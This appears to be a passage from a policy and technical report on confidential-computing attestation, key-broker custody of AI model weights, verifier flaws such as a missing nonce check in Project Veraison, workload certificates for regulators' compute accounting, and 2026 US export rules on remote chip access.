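One way to prevent this is to put the GPU's evidence inside the processor's. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system in which software in the virtual machine obtains the GPU report, combines it with details of the machine, and places the result in a software-writable field of the TDX evidence. The processor's signature then covers the GPU report too. Kostal and colleagues report that the field holds 64 bytes, so a long report has to go in as a digest, with the full version sent alongside. The system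 repeats its attestation roughly every 72 minutes.

The binding works only if the software in the virtual machine correctly identifies where it got the GPU report. The verifier has to compare measurements of that software with reference values before it can rely on the connection.

Kostal and colleagues define how a verifier should report such a combined check. Their format has a field for whether all the components are provably bound to each other, which can be "true", "false" or "unknown". The relying party is supposed to release secrets only if every component passes and the binding holds. The field is optional, so a key broker needs a rule for results without it.

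The draft also assumes that the set of GPUs stays fixed after the cloud provider sets up the machine. The result describes only the moment of collection, so the draft's trust model requires the system to block later changes, such as adding a GPU. The second assumption is that the GPUs don't share confidential data over direct links such as NVIDIA's NVLink. Developers often split large models across several GPUs that exchange data constantly, so the draft's basic scenario doesn't cover some of the machines for which custody matters most. The draft presents a single combined result, but the GPU part still comes from NVIDIA's verifier.

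A second draft, *An EAT Profile for Composite Platform Attestation* (Sun, Krishnamurthy and Golizadeh Mojarad, 2026), covers the whole platform. A security component on the server signs one token that contains digests of the evidence from every device. Each device must use the same nonce, since otherwise someone could combine fresh evidence from the server with old evidence from a GPU. The verifier also needs a trusted list of the expected devices, because the token's signature doesn't show that its list is complete. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their format doesn't prove which physical slot a device occupies, or stop someone from relaying messages to a genuine device elsewhere. They leave attestation by the cloud's tenants out of scope, so the design is more useful to a data centre operator than to a developer who rents a machine from one.

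### Evidence that carries its own checking code

Every type of evidence needs its own checking code, and that code can be a weakness. Trustee, an open-source verifier, has 11 native modules for different platforms. The modules process data that an attacker may have written, and they run with the verifier's full privileges. *TrustMee* points out that a bug in one module could therefore compromise checks for every platform.

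TrustMee moves this code out of the verifier. The evidence arrives with the name of a small program that can check it, or with the program itself. The verifier calculates the program's digest, runs the program in a sandbox that limits what it can access, and applies its own policy to the output. The verifier then signs a result that includes the program's digest and, if the program is signed, the signer's public key.

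The party being checked supplies the program that checks its evidence. To guard against abuse, the policy lists which programs or signers are acceptable, and the verifier picks the policy without relying on anything the program reports. If an attacker sends a program that approves everything, a properly configured policy will reject the result. The relying party also learns which code produced the verdict, which most verification services don't reveal.

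The researchers built programs to check evidence from AMD SEV-SNP, Intel TDX and Intel SGX, and two kinds of software evidence that Trustee can't check without modification. They ran the hardware checks 50 times per setting on one server and compared the delays with Trustee's. With the programs already loaded, the AMD check took 3.67 times as long as Trustee's. Letting the verifier's own code do the cryptography cut this to 1.47 times, or less than 3 milliseconds extra. The TDX and SGX checks were 3.3% and 6.7% faster than Trustee's, but only because the researchers had replaced Intel's checking library with a faster one. The checks were about three times slower than native code that used the same faster library. These delays would hardly matter to a key broker that checks a machine before loading a model.

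The security results are less conclusive because they come from an analysis that assumes no program can escape the sandbox. The sandbox's compiler has had two known flaws that could have allowed an escape, one in 2021 and one in 2023. An approved program that contains a mistake will also give wrong answers about its own platform.

TrustMee could increase reliance on chip makers. Its design expects the maker of each platform to write and sign the checking program, so a relying party that accepted anything NVIDIA signed would also depend on NVIDIA for the checking code. But a policy can also require a program from someone else, and the researchers' replacement for Intel's library shows that outsiders can write one.

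### A missing nonce check

Project Veraison is an open-source verifier that others use as a reference for building their own. In *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, Anton Sokolov tested how Veraison handles evidence from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores measurements and signs them. Sokolov ran an emulated TPM in software on a workstation and sent its evidence through the whole verifier.

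In the first three cases, the verifier correctly passed good evidence, failed evidence with a changed measurement, and failed evidence in which Sokolov had altered one byte. But it never compared the nonce in the evidence with the nonce it had sent, so it would also pass old evidence if someone replayed it. This was hard to notice because the signed result contained the current session's nonce, which the verifier had copied from its own records, not from the evidence.

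Sokolov's fix adds one line of code that extracts the nonce from the evidence and a policy that compares it with the expected nonce. In a test of the corrected verifier, the same evidence passed in its original session and failed when Sokolov replayed it in a new one.

Using an emulated TPM doesn't weaken this finding much, because the fault was in the verifier's logic and would be the same with a real chip. But the test provides no evidence about the security of real TPMs. Sokolov ran only one of the two faulty schemes and found the same omission in the other by reading its code. Veraison's scheme for AMD SEV-SNP does compare the nonces, as do the two other non-TPM schemes that Sokolov read, so the problem doesn't affect every kind of evidence.

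Sokolov reported the gap in June 2026. A contributor proposed a correction in July, and a maintainer approved it. The correction extracts the nonce and adds tests for replay, but doesn't include the policy that compares the two values.

Veraison's signed results looked correct, so a relying party could have found this fault only by reading the code or sending the verifier evidence that should fail. Anyone who relies on an outside verifier can run such a test by replaying old evidence and seeing whether it still passes.

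### What a verifier learns

A verifier receives digests, version numbers, settings, certificates and device identifiers. It doesn't need the model's weights or the hospital's records, and the evidence doesn't contain them. A digest doesn't reveal the file it was computed from, but a verifier that already has a copy of the file can match the two.

The evidence can still reveal much about a developer's operations. NVIDIA says that NRAS collects IP addresses and the certificates that uniquely identify each GPU. It says it uses this data to provide the service, for security and for troubleshooting, and deletes the data when it is no longer needed. A service that checks a developer's whole fleet could estimate how many GPUs the developer uses and when it starts new machines, and would be able to identify machines running old firmware. Sun and colleagues recommend that verifiers give a relying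 party only the result it needs, instead of all the evidence.

A dishonest verifier could do more harm by signing false results than by reading the evidence. In the format from Kostal and colleagues, the verifier can extract a public key from the evidence and pass it to the relying party, which uses it to encrypt secrets for the machine. If the verifier substituted its own public key, the key broker would use that key to encrypt the model's decryption key, which the verifier could then read. The broker could detect the switch by checking the original evidence, but the format doesn't require that evidence to be included.

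## Custody of model weights

Custody schemes try to keep a model's encrypted weights and its decryption key apart everywhere except inside approved machines. A dishonest verifier that diverted the key would still need a copy of the encrypted weights, while a cloud provider that stores the encrypted weights would need only the key.

Secure custody of weights matters most for models that could do serious harm in the wrong hands. According to the security company Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* sets out five security levels and strongly recommends confidential computing for the top two, which cover attackers as capable as nation-states. Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the report.

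### Four ways to have the weights

A party can "have" a model's weights by storing the encrypted file, controlling the key, running the model, or reading the plain weights. For the hospital's hosted model, a different party can do each of these.

| Way of having the weights | Who has it | What that party can do | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing the encrypted file | Cloud provider | Copy, delete or withhold the file | The key |
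| Controlling the key | Custodian | Decide which machines may decrypt the file | A copy of the file |
| Running the model | Hospital | Send records and get answers | The file and the key |
| Reading the plain weights | Developer | Copy, change or run the model anywhere | Nothing |

The custodian here is an outside firm. A developer that ran its own key broker would also be the custodian.

The unencrypted weights must be in the machine's protected memory whenever the hospital runs the model. The hospital can run the model without reading the weights only because the TEE prevents anyone outside it from reading that memory and the serving program outputs only answers.

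A party that both stores the encrypted weights and controls the key can read them. NVIDIA's design therefore separates these roles. The platform's operator gets no model keys, and "by default" the authority that releases keys doesn't administer the host or the virtual machine.

If the hospital runs the model on its own servers, it takes the cloud provider's place and stores the file but still doesn't have the key, and the developer has to guard against its own customer.

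### Custody and provenance

A developer's signature on a model file establishes who made it (provenance) but doesn't restrict who can open it (custody) or what they do with it. If a thief copied the unencrypted weights, the signature on the stolen copy would still be valid.

Custody doesn't establish provenance either. Suppose an attacker impersonates the key broker and replaces the encrypted file. The attacker can't get the real key this way, but it can send the machine a key that opens the substitute file, and the hospital will get answers from the wrong model. The machine could catch this by checking the developer's signature on the decrypted weights, or prevent it by checking the broker's identity before accepting a key. *KBS Attestation Protocol*, which specifies how machines communicate with an open-source key broker, uses HTTPS for the identity check but doesn't specify how the machine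 gets the broker's genuine public key.

### Key brokers

That broker is part of Trustee, the project whose verifier TrustMee used for comparison. Red Hat (2026) describes Trustee as providing both attestation and key release. The broker usually forwards the evidence to Trustee's attestation service instead of interpreting it, and releases the secret if the result satisfies the policy. This is an example of the background-check model.

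The broker holds the key, so it must run somewhere the developer trusts. NVIDIA's *Attestation* tells customers to set up Trustee in a trusted environment, and says that the recommended setup sends evidence to NVIDIA's remote service by default. A developer that ran its own broker with this setup would control the key but still depend on NVIDIA to verify the GPU.

*Key Broker Service* (2024) describes Intel's broker as a bridge between a separate attestation service and the key management systems that companies already use. The broker compares the attestation service's signed verification result with a "key transfer policy" and, if the result qualifies, gives the machine access to the key.

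### How a machine gets the key

The details vary between brokers, but a full custody scheme has roughly these steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights before they leave its systems. Anyone who copies the cloud provider's disks gets a file they can't open.
2. The developer writes and signs a release policy that lists acceptable measurements and hardware. Someone who can edit the stored policy can't add their own program to the list without invalidating the signature.
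3. The machine requests the key, and the broker sends a single-use challenge. This blocks an attacker who recorded the machine's evidence before tampering with it.
4. The machine generates a temporary pair of transport keys inside the TEE. It includes the challenge and a digest of the public key in its evidence, which the chip signs. This blocks an attacker who relays another machine's evidence.
5. A verifier checks the evidence, and the broker applies the policy to the result. This blocks altered serving programs, outdated firmware and GPUs with their protections switched off.
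6. The broker encrypts the model's key with the machine's temporary public key and sends it. Anyone watching the network sees only an encrypted message.
7. The machine decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts serving. It has to renew its authorisation at set intervals, so it can't keep running the model indefinitely after the custodian withdraws access.
8. If the machine misses a renewal, its authorisation lapses, and it has to stop serving and erase the key. Without this rule, an operator could keep using a withdrawn model by disconnecting the machine from the broker.

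In a relay attack, the attacker has an ordinary server and rents a genuine machine that runs the approved software. The ordinary server asks the broker for the key and receives a challenge. The attacker passes the challenge to the genuine machine, which returns fresh evidence with a valid signature and the right measurements. The attacker then forwards this evidence to the broker, where it passes every check. If the broker replies to whoever asked, it sends the key to the ordinary server, where the attacker can read it.

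HTTPS doesn't help here because it protects the connection between the broker and whoever opened it, in this case the attacker. The temporary key prevents the attacker from decrypting the message it receives, because the private half exists only inside the genuine machine. If the attacker gives the broker a different public key, that key won't match the digest in the evidence.

This defence assumes that the approved software puts only its own public keys in the evidence. If the software let outsiders choose the key, an attacker could have the chip sign a digest of the attacker's own key.

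Trustee also lets a machine request several secrets without providing fresh evidence each time. After the machine passes attestation, the broker gives it a session identifier that it can use to request more secrets until the session expires. This saves time, but if an attacker takes over the machine during the session, the broker will still accept its requests.

### Which program gets the key

Evidence about a machine doesn't necessarily show which program on that machine is asking for the key. The confidential-computing company Confidential AI ran into this problem with Kubernetes, software that distributes programs across many machines. It runs them in groups called pods, and one machine can run several pods.

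Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that the company's evidence covers the software present when the virtual machine starts, before anyone knows which pods will run there. Two pods on the same machine therefore have identical evidence. If the broker checked only those launch measurements, any pod could fetch a secret meant for another. For example, a hospital employee could start a small program next to the approved serving program and use it to get the model's key.

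Confidential AI gives each workload an identity and binds it to the attestation evidence. The identity can't come from the Kubernetes control software, which runs outside the protected area and could report a false one. In the finished scheme, a pod gets no key if it runs a different program or runs the approved program with different start-up settings. Red Hat describes another approach, in which every pod runs in its own confidential virtual machine.

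### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, another confidential-computing company, published the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open specification for attaching release conditions to a set of weights. The specification is still a pre-1.0 preview. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that WCM is for developers whose customers insist on running a model on infrastructure the customers control. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, said that "WCM protects the model from the customer".

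Much of the available information about WCM comes from OPAQUE's own staff. Siddique also wrote the Agentic AI Foundation's article about it, and OPAQUE supplied the hardware results that Pogorelec reports.

A manifest identifies the weights and contains the release policy, including the accepted measurements of the serving software and the kinds of hardware evidence the key broker must receive. The builder, which made the model, and the custodian, which runs the key broker, both sign the manifest. Someone who stole only the builder's signing key couldn't approve a new serving program, because the changed manifest would also need the custodian's signature.

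Valid signatures aren't enough, though, because an attacker could write a manifest for the same weights, list a program that leaks them, and sign it with two keys of its own. WCM therefore pins the manifest at the broker. The broker stores the identity of the manifest it should enforce instead of accepting whichever one the requesting machine supplies. Pinning should also stop an attacker from using an old manifest that the real builder and custodian signed before they discovered a flaw in an approved program.

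The Agentic AI Foundation says WCM can connect to OpenSSF Model Signing so that the manifest and the provenance signature refer to the same weights. When a machine requests the key, WCM uses a single-use challenge and a temporary transport key, as in the steps above.

A strict list of measurements slows updates. Even a security fix to the serving software changes its measurement, so the builder and custodian have to sign a new manifest before updated machines can get the key. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* describes a similar delay. If an emergency repair changes a measured component, the broker stops releasing production keys until someone has reviewed, approved and registered the new measurement.

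### Renewing and withdrawing access

The simplest way to withdraw access is to stop releasing the key. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* includes a test where the model's provider disables a key. Decryption should then fail when the machine boots or the service starts. But a machine that is already serving the model has the decrypted weights in memory and may not need the key again until it restarts, which could be weeks later.

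WCM requires running machines to renew their authorisation regularly. After the custodian withdraws access, a machine could keep serving until its next renewal is due, up to an hour later with hourly renewal or a week later with weekly renewal.

Short renewal intervals make the hospital more dependent on the broker. If the broker went offline for longer than the interval, the hospital's model would stop, even though nobody had done anything wrong. The custodian could also switch off the model deliberately, for instance during a payment dispute. A hospital that relied on the model for patient care would want its contract to cover both possibilities.

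The machine also has to enforce the lapse. The Agentic AI Foundation warns that deployment teams must connect the renewal rules to the program that serves the model and to a suitable time source. If the hospital could slow the program's clock, the program would keep running past the deadline. Changing a status from "active" to "lapsed" in Python doesn't show that the key has been erased from the machine's memory. The program must also clear the decrypted weights, because erasing the key leaves them in place.

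### How far OPAQUE has tested it

OPAQUE provides an example that anyone can run. It creates a manifest, signs it with builder and custodian keys, and pins it at a broker. It then requests the key twice, first with the approved measurement and then with one representing a modified serving program. In the run Siddique describes, the broker released the key for the first request and refused the second because its measurement wasn't on the accepted list.

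This example tests only the policy's logic. Pogorelec notes that the broker and the workload run in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The example doesn't load any weights, use a TEE, or test the encrypted delivery that protects against relaying.

OPAQUE also published a suite of 91 conformance cases, and its reference software passes all of them. The suite has 32 cases at the first level, 37 at the second, 12 at the third and 10 at the fourth. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, they cover manifest signatures, key release, custody while the model is running, and the lineage of derived models. The suite uses synthetic evidence with made-up certificate roots for the processor, and doesn't cryptographically check any GPU evidence. A pass shows that the software makes the decisions its designers intended on those inputs. Siddique describes the run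 as a self-test, not independent certification.

OPAQUE separately reports running the key exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers hosted on Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud. These hardware runs are more relevant to whether the scheme works in practice. But the published description doesn't make clear whether any single run combined processor and GPU evidence, which a developer would need for a large model. A successful exchange with an honest machine also doesn't show that a dishonest one couldn't get the key.

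The company says two independent builds of its Python toolkit produced identical output across 5,948 files. This helps verify that a copy of the toolkit matches its source code, but it isn't evidence that the code is secure.

### What key release can't prevent

An approved program can still leak the weights, through a built-in export function or by accident. The developer usually chooses or approves this program, so an accidental leak seems more likely than a deliberate one. A debugging feature might write memory to disk, or a flaw might let a specially written request take over the program. NVIDIA says its design doesn't protect against vulnerable inference code. It also says parties can often agree on measured builds without unrestricted access to each other's source code, but high-assurance deployments may need source review or an outside audit.

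Network restrictions don't necessarily protect the weights. In NVIDIA's design, the customer, here the hospital, controls which outgoing connections the service may make. That helps the hospital keep its records from leaking to the developer, but it doesn't stop the hospital from taking the weights. The serving program itself would have to block any attempt to send them out.

Withdrawing access can't recall a copy of the unencrypted weights. The developer can encrypt the model again with a new key, but anyone who kept the old encrypted file and the old key can still decrypt that file. Renewal controls only machines still running the approved program. An attacker who extracts a signing key from a chip can also use it to sign evidence that passes the broker's checks.

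Whoever controls the broker can do the most damage. A custodian whose broker stores the key in ordinary memory could copy the key and decrypt any copy of the file it obtained. Running the broker in a confidential virtual machine, as Confidential AI does, makes copying the key harder. But a custodian that controls the policy could still write a program that decrypts the weights and sends them out, add the program's measurement to the accepted list, and run it on a genuine machine. The chip would report the measurement accurately, and the broker would release the key.

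WCM's joint signatures are meant to prevent such a change without the builder's consent. But the custodian runs the broker that checks those signatures. If the custodian could replace the broker's software with a version that ignored the builder's signature, the requirement would have no effect. A developer using an outside custodian should therefore ask for evidence about the broker before handing over the key, and check that the measured software enforces the manifest.

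Control over reference values can give a party similar power. NVIDIA's key-release authority holds these values in the design for confidential virtual machines, but in the container version of NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the confidential-computing software supplier and the platform operator register them. The encryption is supposed to keep out the operator, among others. If the operator could register a value without the developer's approval, and the release policy accepted any registered value, the operator could approve its own altered program.

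In the virtual-machine version of NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, a model's provider uploads the keys and the release policy to a key management system on the customer's premises. NVIDIA says its design lets the provider keep "exclusive control" of the weights on those premises, but this is true only if the customer's administrators can't extract the keys or change the policy.

Logs could help the developer notice a bad key release. NVIDIA recommends recording the virtual machine's identity, the measurement, the policy version, the decision and the time. A developer who saw an unfamiliar measurement could investigate, although the weights might already have been stolen. But the key-release authority is also responsible for auditing its own releases, so a dishonest authority could leave the entry out.

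## Certifying how compute was used

A developer can't investigate a key release that its custodian didn't log, and a regulator has a similar problem with a training run that a developer doesn't report.

### What a certificate could claim

A regulator could ask for certificates showing which chips ran, how many operations (additions and multiplications) they performed, whether the job was training or inference, and which data and weights it used. It would also want to know that the company ran nothing else.

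The chips and their software can produce evidence for all of these claims except the last. Each chip signs with its own key, which identifies it, and meters on the chip can count operations. Software on the machines can record the job's code and take digests of the data and weights. If the regulator later requests those files, it can use the digests to check that the developer provides the right ones. Any of this evidence could be false, but the regulator can examine it.

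The claim that a developer ran no secret jobs is the hardest to certify because a secret job needn't produce any evidence. The developer could run it on the certified chips at another time, hide it inside a declared job, connect unlisted chips to the cluster, or use a data centre the regulator doesn't know about. Checking the signatures on the certificates the developer submitted wouldn't expose any of these.

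One way round this is to account for all of the company's computing instead of trying to prove the negative claim. If the regulator knows every chip the company has, it can estimate how much they could have computed in a given period and ask for certificates that add up to that amount. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. It doesn't cover chips the regulator doesn't know about, and attestation can't find those either. For hidden data centres, Baker and colleagues look to whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. Their proposals cover only computing that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months, so small secret jobs are out of scope.

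### How workload certificates would work

Baker and colleagues propose workload certificates that depend on secure boot, which lets a chip start only software with an approved signature. They assume that every AI chip and ordinary processor in the cluster has secure boot, and that tampering with it would leave traces.

The developer declares the type of job and the memory locations of the weights and data, but not the code, which it has to load onto the machines anyway.

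To check the declaration, the approved system software has to look at what the chips do internally. If it only watched what enters and leaves the cluster, the developer could disguise a forbidden model's weights as harmless output, or generate training data inside the cluster. During training, chips regularly pool their results in a step called all-reduce, which involves the model's weights. If a block of memory that the developer had labelled as weights never took part in that step, for instance, the label would look doubtful.

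The regulator could also run its own tests inside a TEE, as Baker and colleagues suggest, instead of relying on the system software's checks. The developer wouldn't see the full tests, which should make them harder to evade. The tests could return only a few bits of information, to limit what the regulator learns about the model.

It isn't yet clear that such checks can work against a developer who is trying to defeat them. Baker and colleagues list checking deliberately obscured code as an open problem. In one attack they describe, a developer submits "training" code that overwrites the weights with values the developer computed earlier and hid in the dataset, instead of training on the data.

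To stop a developer from discarding certificates, the regulator would request each chip's certificate count with a nonce, so that the developer couldn't reuse an older, lower count. A chip could also hold the certificates in memory that is erased when the power goes off. The regulator would give the chip a password at start-up and request it later, and a chip that had lost power in between would no longer have it.

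A stricter option is offline licensing, in which a chip loses some of its functions unless it regularly sends in its certificates and receives a confirmation. This lets the regulator disable a company's chips. Baker and colleagues are wary of verification tools that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

All of this works only while the approved software is running. A developer could finish a declared job, restart the chips with its own software, run a secret job and put the approved software back. Baker and colleagues suggest a hardware counter that counts the clock cycles a chip runs without properly signed firmware. Other options are a firmware update that makes secure boot impossible to turn off, and electricity meters outside the chip.

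### Mixing honest and dishonest chips

A developer could also build a cluster in which only some chips produce certificates, and the others could exchange data with them without logging it. A rigged processor could give a compliant AI chip instructions that never appear in the log.

Baker and colleagues suggest two defences. Each compliant chip could require its neighbours to present a certificate, signed by the regulator, showing that they run the same protocol. Alternatively, the cluster's main processor could list every chip's identity in the workload certificate, and the regulator could check the list for additions or omissions. The second defence works only if the main processor reports the chips accurately, so the regulator would need evidence from that processor too.

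Checking the chips once isn't enough, because the developer could reconnect the cables afterwards. Baker and colleagues propose encrypting the links between chips, repeating the challenges, or installing tamper-evident cameras in the data centre. These measures address unlisted chips that work alongside certified ones, but not a separate cluster made up entirely of unlisted chips.

### Adding up the operations

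Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and runs them for 90 days. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other, so the company reports 40% utilisation, meaning that the chips achieved 40% of their top speed on average. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the cluster performed about:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

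The company declares one training run, of a model with 10¹¹ parameters (weights) on 10¹³ tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. A common rule of thumb puts the operations needed for training at 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. The declared run therefore needed about:

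6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

The declared run accounts for less than a fifth of the operations the cluster performed. The whole cluster could have finished that run in about 17 days, and the company still has to account for the other 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

The rest of the compute may have innocent explanations, such as failed runs, smaller experiments, safety tests and serving customers, and each would need its own certificates. If the company said it had used all of the rest to serve the same model, that would imply about 125 trillion tokens, since inference takes about two operations per parameter per token. The regulator could compare that figure with the company's bills to customers.

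The 6ND rule is approximate, but its errors don't explain the gap. Some developers save memory by calculating intermediate results twice, which can raise the total to about 8ND, or 8 × 10²⁴ operations here. Other models use only some of their parameters for each token and need fewer operations than the rule predicts, which would widen the gap.

The gap could matter legally. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the EU's AI Act places extra obligations on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The declared run falls below that threshold, but the unexplained operations would be enough for a run two and a half times the threshold.

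A company that wanted to hide such a run could report a lower utilisation figure and blame a slow network or frequent breakdowns, both of which are common enough to be believable.

| Utilisation the company reports | Operations this implies | Left to explain after the declared run |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (true) | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 30% | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 20% | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
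| 7.7% | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | Nothing |

A report of 7.7% might make a regulator suspicious, but even reporting 30% instead of 40% hides 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is more than the entire declared run.

Counting chip-hours instead of operations doesn't fix this. The company has to account for the cluster's 21.6 million chip-hours over the 90 days, and it could claim that its 17-day run used all of them, so that every chip-hour would have a certificate. The regulator needs either a trustworthy count of operations or its own estimate of how fast the declared job should have run.

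Baker and colleagues list both that estimate and predicting how much power a given job should draw as open research problems. Power readings might well expose a large lie, since chips that spend most of their time waiting should use less electricity than busy ones. Re-running part of the job would also give the regulator a speed to compare with the company's claim.

The other numbers in the calculation can also be false. The company could exaggerate the size of the declared run, for example by claiming 5.2 × 10¹³ tokens, which would account for all 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. It could run the chips above their rated speed, so that each chip-hour contained more operations than the regulator assumed. It could also hide some chips, and 2,000 unlisted chips of the same type could perform 6.2 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, enough to repeat the declared run.

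### What works now

Ansari reviewed the published research on 20 hardware-level mechanisms for governing AI computing and rated each as "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires R&D" or "speculative". A "near-term" mechanism needs engineering work but no fundamental research, while one that "requires R&D" has no working prototype. Where the literature conflicted, Ansari chose the more cautious rating. The ratings don't cover anything chip makers may have built but not published.

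The monitoring mechanisms that work now mostly rely on the cloud provider's records instead of the chip's. Providers already record chip-hours, chip types and network use for billing, and Ansari rates this as currently deployable. But each provider sees only its own customers, and nobody collects such records for a company that runs its own data centre.

Software can also classify jobs from signs such as power and network use. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, and rates the method as deployable for providers whose customers aren't trying to hide anything. Researchers haven't systematically tested the classifiers on jobs disguised as other work, and they become less accurate when a customer spreads training across several providers.

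Power monitoring can be deployed for coarse detection. It can show that a large cluster is busy, but not whether the cluster is training a model or simulating the climate. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise false alarms.

On-chip metering could supply the trustworthy count of operations that the example needs, but it still requires R&D. Chip area doesn't seem to be the obstacle. In one proposal, 10,000 small security blocks, each allowing a limited amount of computation before needing a new licence, would add less than 1% to the area of an NVIDIA H100. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and power, but they were designed for debugging and are accessible through firmware interfaces. Ansari therefore considers them the weakest basis for metering against a dishonest operator.

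Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to fully develop on-chip mechanisms, and another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. If that work had begun when Ansari's paper appeared in April 2026, the chips would become widespread between late 2031 and 2034.

The same paper concludes that the mechanisms most needed to verify a treaty are also the least mature. These include on-chip metering, enforcement built into the hardware, and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. Ansari argues that such hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves signs that inspectors can find, as it does with the seals used in nuclear inspections. That standard suits compute reporting better than custody of weights, where inspectors may discover a broken seal too late.

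### Who fills the roles

Which party fills each role from RFC 9334 depends on who is reporting to whom. The table shows how the roles could be assigned if chips supplied the evidence.

| | Company reporting to a regulator | Cloud provider reporting on customers | Two states checking each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attester | The company's machines | The provider's machines | Each state's machines |
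| Endorser | Chip maker | Chip maker | Chip maker in one of the states |
| Verifier | Regulator or outside auditor | Government agency or outside auditor | Each state, for the other's evidence |
| Relying party | Regulator | Government agency | Each state |
| Who may want to deceive | The company | The customer, perhaps with the provider's help | Either state |

A company reporting to a regulator is the simplest case, because the chip maker is usually a separate business with no obvious reason to lie for one customer. The regulator still needs a verifier that the company doesn't control. At present, regulators generally have no hardware evidence to verify. According to Ansari, the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on companies' self-reported figures and have no independent technical way to check them.

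### The US rule on remote access

A cloud provider knows who is paying for its chips, so governments can ask it to report on its customers. The US took a similar step in November 2026 by extending its export controls to chips that Chinese companies use remotely.

Before then, a Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced American chips could often rent them in another country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the US export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), decided in 2009 and confirmed in 2014 that its rules didn't cover computing power supplied through the cloud. The agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the new rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries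 to get round existing restrictions. "Super intelligence" is the US government's official term for AI.

The rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. If the chips in the worked example reach their rated speed on 16-bit numbers, each has a TPP of 16,000, and the threshold is 750 chips.

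TPP measures how much computing power a customer can use at once, not how much it has used or what for. A provider can therefore apply the threshold using its rental records, without workload certificates. The provider has to add together the computing power of data centres that it has networked to work as one. The rule also covers changes after export, so a data centre that bought its chips for European customers would need a licence before giving a Chinese company access above the threshold.

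The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership by companies in the restricted countries, in its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Data centres that already serve such companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, and BIS reviews applications case by case. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the US. According to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), the exemption depends on monthly reports.

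None of the duties in the agency's summary of the rule involves signed evidence from a chip. The provider checks who its customer is, and BIS checks the provider's licence application. As the relying party, BIS depends on the provider's investigation rather than an attestation result. A customer could pass by hiding its Chinese parent company well enough, or by renting 700 chips from each of several unconnected providers, if none knew about the others.

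One exemption from the licence requirement for data centres depends on what the chips are doing. It covers commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to suggest products and posts. A provider relying on this exemption would want to know that its customer wasn't training a language model on the same chips. Workload certificates could help, but a classifier that only separates AI training from other computing might not, since companies also train recommender systems.

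An earlier rule comes closer to requiring a certification, though it too is about identity. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of NVIDIA's H200 and similar chips to China and Macau. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, exporters had to list any intended remote users in China and several other countries, and describe how the recipient would screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

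### Two states and one chip maker

Two states would find it harder to verify each other's compute use if both used chips from a company based in one of them. The company's home state could accept its certificates with some confidence. The importing state would have to rely on a company that the other government might be able to pressure, and that could sign certificates for chips that don't exist. It might also worry about hidden functions in the imported chips, a concern China has already raised about NVIDIA's H20.

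The chip maker could also distort the accounting by understating how fast its chips are. If the chips in the worked example could really perform 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, the chip-making state could report 10¹⁵, account for all 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and secretly use another 3.1 × 10²⁵.

Baker and colleagues suggest that the importing state could roughly check the speed of new chips by comparing them with ones it already knows. For a precise check, inspectors could strip a chip layer by layer, scan each layer with an electron microscope, and compare the result with the maker's disclosed design. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, but inspectors could save time by scanning different layers of several identical chips in parallel. Because scanning is expensive and destroys the chips, they would examine only a random sample. They would also have to check the disclosed design for backdoors,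 and even a perfect scan wouldn't show whether the maker had kept a copy of a chip's signing key.

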